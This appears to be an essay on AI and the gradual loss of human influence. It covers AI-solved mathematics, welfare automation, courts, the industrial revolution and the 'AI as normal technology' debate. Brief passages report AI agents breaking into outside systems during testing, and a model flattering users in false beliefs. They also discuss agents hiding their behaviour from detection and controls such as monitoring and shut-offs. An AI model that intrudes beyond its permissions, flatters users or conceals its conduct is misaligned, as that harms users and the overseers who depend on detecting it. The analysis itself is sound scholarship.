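The companies are trying different ways of sharing credit. Anthropic let the computer scientists Virginia Williams and Josh Alman write up and announce an important result that depended on an idea from its model, and paid them. Readers got a clear explanation, but Anthropic had chosen who would give it. OpenAI published everything at once, which let anyone join in but left mathematicians to do the explaining, often for little recognition. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a show of power and asked mathematicians to stop working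 with OpenAI, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Aaronson also wanted AI companies to behave better, but he thought it untenable to say that nobody should use AI to solve mathematicians' open problems, because anyone has always been free to solve them.

### Freed from proving, or unable to judge

The optimists expect mathematicians to spend their time on better things. In a guest post on Aaronson's blog, the computer scientists Pravesh Kothari, Raghu Meka and Prasad Raghavendra imagined that a machine existed in 1965 that could tell whether any problem has a fast solution. Researchers would still have wanted to know why some problems are hard, and needed a theory to explain the pattern. The three proposed that leading conferences accept short papers that introduce a new definition, question or theory. A Lean file would replace the written proof, and reviewers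 would ignore how difficult the proof was. At present a researcher may spend years proving that a new concept is useful. If AI can do that in an afternoon, she can try many more concepts.

Nobody yet knows whether people would be good at this without having proved things first. The political scientist Kevin Munger argued in *Saving Academics from Themselves* that a published paper is only a relic of research, and that doing the research is what makes someone an expert. He also thought that experts will have to check AI's work for some time. His point about checking is weaker for mathematics, because he was writing about social science, where no program can verify a conclusion. But a Lean file doesn't show which of 372 results deserve a month of somebody's time. Moshkovitz could find the important idea in a bad paper because she had spent seventeen years failing to prove the same thing. Hartzog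 and Silbey's charge that AI erodes expertise is unusually clear in this case.

Chess gives some reason to hope that students will still master skills in which machines surpass them. Computers have beaten the best players since the late 1990s, and young players now learn from them and reach a high standard early. But they still play thousands of games without help, because tournaments ban computers. Mathematics students could practise in the same way, and undergraduates always have, by proving theorems that others proved long ago. The danger comes in the doctorate, when students used to learn by proving something new. An exercise can teach the same skills, but it is harder to spend four years on one if a model can finish it in a morning and no employer values the work.

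Falling enrolment in computing, a related subject, suggests that people do respond to such prospects. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science in the United States fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, although total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, according to Business Standard. Over two years, these programmes lost 18 per cent of their undergraduates and 27 per cent of their graduate students. Press reports link the fall to AI and to the loss of entry-level programming jobs, but tighter visa rules may explain part of the drop among graduate students. Mathematics may lose fewer students, because it attracts more people who love the subject for itself, while most computing students want a job in industry. Mathematics can also lose leading researchers to AI companies. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced a few hours later that he was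 joining OpenAI, according to Coda Story.

### New methods and old values

Mathematics depends most on people who understand it well enough to decide what is worth asking and to teach others. AI hasn't taken over that role, although it has taken over much of the proving that used to prepare people for it. It may also have started choosing questions. Infobae reported that several mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model posed some of the problems it solved, because they were so specific that nobody at the company was likely to have thought of them. After the release, an independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted warned that research cannot consist only of understanding what AI companies produce. The group asked for fair access to the models and enough computing power for mathematicians to pursue their own questions.

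Mathematicians are very good at noticing false theorems, but they have no similar test for a loss of understanding. OpenAI found its sign error within a day, Lean catches mistakes that referees miss, and anyone can download the files and check them. But if the number of people who can explain a field falls from forty to three, no journal has to publish a correction, because every theorem in the field is still true.

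Some of the change is permanent. The Riemann hypothesis can't become an open problem again, so it can no longer test a new generation's ideas. Most of the rest can still be reversed, because the textbooks still exist and thousands of living people learned to prove theorems without AI. Reversing it will be harder in thirty years. Thurston wrote in 2010 that mathematical understanding often decays, because experts retire, die, or move on and forget. Universities could preserve the skill of proving theorems without AI by continuing to hire people who have it, even when companies get proofs more cheaply from a model.

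The methods of mathematics have changed within about a year, but its stated values have hardly changed. Thurston put understanding first in 1994, as did the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg at a 2023 National Academies workshop and the medallists in 2026. The profession's rewards were less consistent with those values, since the biggest prizes and the best jobs usually went to people who solved famous problems. Kothari, Meka and Raghavendra admitted that even their own conceptual work had mostly served to answer such questions. While only people could prove theorems, mathematicians rarely had to choose between rewarding proofs and rewarding understanding. Now they do, for example when a hiring committee compares a candidate who has explained an AI's proof beautifully with one who has published ten proofs that nobody can follow.

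## How the cases compare with each other and with earlier technologies

AI has gone furthest in mathematics, where it now does much of the central work, while Argentina's automated companies are only proposed in a bill. The table compares the seven cases on the four questions and the degree of legal disruption.

| Case | Essential human role | How far AI has taken it over | Who notices and corrects harm | Chance of going back | Legal disruption |
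| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | Managers who answer for decisions | Under the bill, could do all the daily work beneath one human administrator | Creditors and courts, but no staff who might object | Good, since Congress has not passed the bill | Development; displacement where code runs the company |
| Courts | Judges who weigh arguments and lawyers who vouch for them | Assists, though some people sign its drafts unread | Opposing lawyers and appeal courts | Good while trained lawyers remain | Development |
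| Welfare | Officials who look for evidence | Simple software replaced them | Courts, after four years | The government ended averaging and refunded money, but late | Displacement; for a time the law had little force |
| Wages and taxes | Workers whose pay supports households and the state | Mostly assists; may replace some beginners | Voters, unions and legislatures | Governments can change taxes, but owners can move profits | Little so far |
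| Elections | Voters who form their own views | Makes ads and argues with voters | Opponents and journalists, for public messages only | Good for one result, poor for lost trust | Development |
| Personal judgement | People who decide for themselves | Mostly assists; decides for a few heavy users | Friends, or users themselves, who often don't notice | Good for most adults, unknown for teenagers | Little so far |
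| Mathematics | People who understand the subject and choose its questions | Does much of the proving | Colleagues and Lean catch false proofs but not lost understanding | Good while people trained without AI still work | Development of professional rules |

### Who corrected the harm

Software replaced people most completely in Australia's welfare office, where its central step was simple division. Mathematicians still choose most of the questions they work on, even though models can now settle famous old problems. So a system's power is a poor guide to how much people lose. In Australia, it mattered more that the government wanted to save money and that the people who lost out were poor and scattered.

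People corrected mistakes fastest when somebody could see the mistake, suffered from it and had somewhere to complain. The lawyers who exposed the errors in the CorMedix opinion had a client to defend. James Talarico could object to a deepfake because everyone could watch it. But the Australian tribunal members who understood what was wrong with averaging could cancel only one debt at a time. Harm is hardest to correct when it happens in private and the victim likes it. For example, users whom Claude had encouraged in false beliefs often gave the conversation a thumbs up.

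AI could replace many of the people who correct mistakes, such as junior lawyers who look up citations, reporters who trace the source of a video, and referees who read proofs. This would not always be a loss, since a program that looked up every citation would have saved many courts a lot of trouble. But an AI checker may share the faults of what it checks. If both lawyers in a case and the judge's clerk used the same model, and it misread the same precedent for all three, nobody in the courtroom would have a reason to object, even though the court would still have two sides, a judge and a right of appeal.

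Most of the legal change has been what Maas calls development, the mildest of his three degrees. Courts fined lawyers under existing rules, and American states required labels on deepfakes. The exception is Australia, where a calculation replaced the legal test for a debt. But most of these cases cover only a few years, and the effects of earlier technologies on people's lives took decades to appear.

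### The industrial revolution

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose 46 per cent, but real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose only 12 per cent. The economic historian Robert Allen published this comparison in 2009 and called the period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in 1845. In the sixty years after 1840, real wages grew faster than output per worker.

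| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Suppose that in 1780 a worker produced goods worth 100 and earned 60. On these figures, a worker in 1840 produced 146 and earned 67, so labour's share had fallen from 60 to 46 per cent. By 1900 a worker produced 277 and earned 150, so the share had risen to 54 per cent. Most people who started work in 1780 had died before this recovery began. The shares are only a rough illustration, because historians use different price indexes for wages and for output.

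Historians disagree about how long the pause lasted. Gregory Clark, who used different price data, found that wages began to rise soon after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815. Average wages also don't show that some people lost nearly everything. Handloom weavers did well at first, because spinning machines supplied them with cheap yarn, but then power looms took over their work. Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers in the cotton trade in 1820 and about 40,000 in 1850. Parliament had refused the weavers' request for a minimum wage in 1808.

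Allen's explanation is that new machines made capital more profitable and factory owners paid for new factories mainly out of their profits, so profits took a growing part of national income. Once enough capital had accumulated, each worker had more equipment to use, and wages began to rise with output. This recovery depended on every new mill needing people to run it. If AI systems could run the mills too, more investment might add machines but do little to raise wages.

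### Did workers win because employers needed them?

According to Allen's figures, British wages began their long rise when only about one man in five could vote and unions had few rights. Demand for labour therefore probably raised wages more than politics did, as Kulveit and colleagues' idea of implicit alignment would predict.

Factory laws fit that idea less well. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited the hours of older children and provided for four inspectors to enforce the rules. Mill children could hardly bargain, and most of their parents could not vote. Campaigners such as Lord Ashley, an evangelical aristocrat, were largely responsible for the law. When Parliament shortened the working day in 1847, it also helped that many landowners resented the mill owners, who had just defeated them over taxes on imported grain.

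Unions relied more directly on employers needing their members' labour. Parliament lifted its ban on unions in 1824, but in 1834 a court sentenced six farm labourers from Tolpuddle to transportation to Australia for swearing a union oath. Strikers had little legal protection until the 1870s. In 1889 London's dockers struck for sixpence an hour and won. They were unskilled, and employers could have hired other men, but pickets kept most replacements away. Supporters in Australia sent more than £30,000, which helped the dockers hold out, but the strike hurt employers because no machine could unload the ships.

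Fear of unrest was a major reason Britain extended the vote. In 1842 the Chartists, a mass movement for democratic reform, presented a petition with more than three million signatures, and the House of Commons refused to hear them. In 1866 a crowd pulled down the railings of Hyde Park, and the next year Parliament roughly doubled the electorate, mainly by adding working men in towns. Party rivalry mattered too, because the Conservatives hoped to win over the new voters. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that rulers in several European countries extended the vote to prevent revolution, since people would not trust a promise of better treatment that rulers could easily take back.

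Workers whom employers no longer needed could also frighten politicians. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places close to the farm riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform. Many of the rioters had lost their winter work to threshing machines. But the rioters themselves gained little. The Reform Act of 1832 did not give farm labourers the vote, and the authorities hanged 19 rioters and transported almost 500.

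So employers' need for labour explains the rise in wages better than it explains the new laws. People with little economic leverage also gained from compassion, quarrels among the powerful and the threat of disorder. This supports Jedlička's complaint that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict. But rioters would be less of a threat to a government if its police were machines. British history also cannot show whether the laws would have lasted if employers had stopped needing workers, because that never happened.

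### The printing press, and whose institutions adapted

Printing spread across Europe from the 1450s. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) notes that printing made ideas much cheaper to copy and helped bring about the Reformation and scientific communities, and that societies took decades to adopt and govern it. Some of the adjustment was terrible. Printers sold witch-hunting manuals as well as Bibles, and the press was one of several causes of more than a century of religious wars. Governments and the Catholic Church tried licences and lists of forbidden books, and Britain gave authors statutory copyright only in 1710. Scribes lost much of their work, but a press could only copy what somebody had written, so cheap books increased the demand for writers, editors and teachers.

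From this and other cases, Makrehchi concludes that societies have always absorbed such shocks into new institutions. His examples include the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, which he thinks was "absorbed within evolving state and market dynamics". That may be true of Spain, but disease and conquest killed most of the people of the Americas, and the Aztec and Inca states never returned. The institutions that adapted belonged to the conquerors, so even if every past shock ended with working governments and markets, the people who lived through it may not have kept their power to shape their society.

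### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for expecting institutions to adapt. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they think AI may change society as much as those did, but over decades and under human control.

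The change is slow, they argue, because a new AI method affects the economy only after someone has built a product with it, people have started to use the product, and organisations have changed how they work. Electric motors brought little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings, jobs and training around them. Adoption is especially slow for risky uses. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is useless for an early warning. Even in ordinary work, use was light at first. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it in at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

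Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities may grow indefinitely, but think people can stay in control by deciding how much power to give it. They don't want a person to approve every action, because either that person will approve actions without checking them or the company will lose business to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, limits on what AI systems can access, and actions that people can reverse. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results.

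This is close to the view of Kulveit and colleagues, who also think that competition punishes firms for keeping people involved. The two groups disagree about whether governments can stop the race. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that regulators ended similar races in meatpacking, mining, steamboats and aviation by penalizing companies for poor safety. They admit that this has worked badly for social media, where it is much harder to prove what caused the harm. Most of the seven cases look more like social media than aviation in this respect.

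Their main policy is resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. It includes protecting the free press and fair labour markets, requiring companies to report incidents, protecting whistleblowers and helping defenders to use AI. They oppose nonproliferation, which would limit powerful AI to a few approved developers, because a single leak could defeat it and it would concentrate power. They think inequality, concentrated power, lost trust and democratic decline are unlikely to be existential risks, but are more important than the risk of an AI system seizing control.

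They give less support for that last judgement than for their account of slow adoption. They also decline to forecast beyond the world they describe, arguing that nobody at the start of the industrial revolution could have predicted computers. This is sensible, but it means their argument cannot rule out a permanent loss of human influence later.

### How their forecast has done since 2025

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems while their developers were still testing them. That September, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development, had been too confident that companies would take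 basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

They also claimed to have been right that warning signs would appear gradually. The agents' bad behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were poor at hiding what they did. This is fairly good evidence that people will get some warning, but it comes only from detected incidents, so it leaves out any agent that hid its behaviour well.

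The job market has mostly gone as they predicted. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that AI already writes most code but that the number of software engineers is still growing. He divided their work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it (which includes checking it and answering for it). AI has shrunk the building part, and the other two have expanded. This is consistent with the lack of strong evidence that AI has lowered labour's share of income. It also fits the payroll data on young workers, though that is less reassuring, because many beginners learned to decide what to build by writing code.

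His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, suggested that future companies might be built around AI and need much less human judgement. Argentina's bill would allow companies close to this, though it still requires a human administrator. If such firms outperformed ordinary ones while their administrators did almost nothing, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan's view.

Mathematics is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They predicted that AI would far surpass people in relatively few real-world mental tasks, yet within about a year AI settled problems that had defeated the best mathematicians for generations. Their theory can partly explain this, because a proof has no customers, needs no licence, harms nobody if it is wrong, and can be checked by a program. Progress in mathematics therefore need not mean equal progress in hospitals, but it does suggest that the old limits on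 speed can disappear quickly wherever checking becomes automatic.

Courts raise a different problem. In 2025 the essay reported no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks. Lawyers have since filed hundreds of documents with citations invented by AI, and judges have used chatbots too. Courts did not have to reorganise first, because a lawyer could start using the technology alone. The total hours of use may be small, but even brief use can cause a client to lose her case.

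The persuasion experiments only partly test another prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has beaten elite debaters at changing participants' opinions, at no risk to the participants, and canvassers at raising donations of a few pence. They had already argued that such low-stakes decisions show little about whether AI could persuade someone to commit a seriously harmful act.

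In May 2026 they clarified that slow adoption does not protect society from misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to change its habits. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary limits on what companies may release. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they replied that such limits would gain a few months at most, since other developers soon match the best models. They pointed out that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, and encryption later made online banking possible.

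They also admitted that governments had done little to build resilience, and blamed slow and divided policymaking in Washington. This is a serious weakness because their programme depends on capable public institutions, and whether those will stay capable is part of the dispute. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects more of their argument, denying that advanced AI will spread slowly or that human control is enough if the AI system's own goals are wrong.

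Some historians of technology see nothing unusual about AI yet. In November 2026, Lee Vinsel wrote in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". He may be right about adoption, but a technology that people take up in a fairly ordinary way can still put others out of work, as the power loom did to handloom weavers.

### What might make AI different

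Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will leave people few other tasks to move to. The economist Wassily Leontief raised a similar concern in the early 1980s, when he compared workers with horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and lorries could do nearly all their work. Horses could not vote, own property or riot, so the comparison holds only for people who have nothing but their labour to offer.

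The idea that AI will be general enough to do the same to people is still largely a forecast. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano, an economist, expects a revolution perhaps as big as the industrial one, but for mental work. He thinks slow steps such as clinical trials will hold back growth, and that AI has so far helped workers more than it has replaced them. The record is unclear even for translation, an occupation exposed to AI. Garicano said the amount of translation work had not dropped, while Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that translators had suffered substantial job losses.

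The difference people mention most is speed. In The Good Fight's *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, the philosopher Dan Williams expects a change at least as large as the industrial revolution in a much shorter time. By Makrehchi's test, AI is following the old pattern if labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, but not if change overwhelms them within months. The results so far are mixed. The website arXiv limited submissions soon after AI papers became a burden, while the European Union postponed its main rules on high-risk AI by 16 months or more. Parliament was much slower in the industrial revolution, passing its first factory law in 1802 and appointing inspectors to enforce such laws only in 1833.

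A fast change may be worse in other ways, but it can be easier to reverse than a slow one. If AI transformed a profession in five years, most of its experienced members would still be alive and could teach their skills to others if the change went badly. If the change took forty years, those skills could disappear without anyone deciding to give them up.

AI can also replace the judgement that people use to correct their institutions. Steam power could replace a mill worker's strength but not a factory inspector's judgement, whereas AI can do some of an inspector's work. This could be a great help. The first four inspectors had to cover the whole country, and with AI they might have read the records of every mill. Using AI this way becomes dangerous if the mill owners supply the system, or if the inspectors can no longer tell when it is wrong.

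Finally, AI agents can take part in institutions. Power looms could not buy property, write to newspapers or lobby Parliament. Corporations have long done all these things, but they needed human staff, who could refuse or disclose what they were asked to do. AI agents can already pose as citizens online, and Anthropic has listed Claude as the author of a mathematics paper. But a person or company has to deploy these agents, so this difference does not in itself remove human responsibility. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026), the journalist Parmy Olson objected to a description of OpenAI's agents as a civilisation whose members felt frustration and sacrificed themselves. She thought such language distracted readers from OpenAI's failure to act on warning signs it had noticed months earlier.

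### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some ethicists make a similar complaint about the focus on existential risk. *AI and the falling sky* (2024), a paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, argues that talk of extinction makes headlines and draws attention away from harms AI is causing now. It also warns of a conflict of interest when leaders of technology companies lead the public debate on AI ethics. The paper calls for societies to share AI's benefits and risks fairly, especially with groups that have suffered discrimination. It does not dismiss existential risk, but argues that people should consider it alongside present harms and dangers unrelated to AI.

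In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias, or benefits, then asked how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

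This is good evidence that people can worry about both, but it does not settle the dispute. Reading a few headlines is different from years of news coverage, and people can express any number of worries in a survey without giving one up. Parliaments, however, have limited time for debate, and a foundation that funds research on rogue AI cannot spend the same money on wrongful welfare debts. To test whether distraction happens in such institutions, researchers would have to follow laws, budgets and news coverage over time.

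The two camps may also disagree less about values than they appear to. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions. Guests on one podcast are a narrow sample, but the finding suggests that evidence could settle part of the dispute over existential risk.

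Some measures would help with both present harms and existential risk. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor listed transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers among the policies that both sides support, and said they had yet to see concrete federal action on them in the United States. If so, efforts to prevent extinction do not explain why lawmakers neglected present harms. For institutions, existential risk also cannot be separated neatly from present harm, because a law graduate who cannot find a first job today means one fewer experienced lawyer in twenty years.
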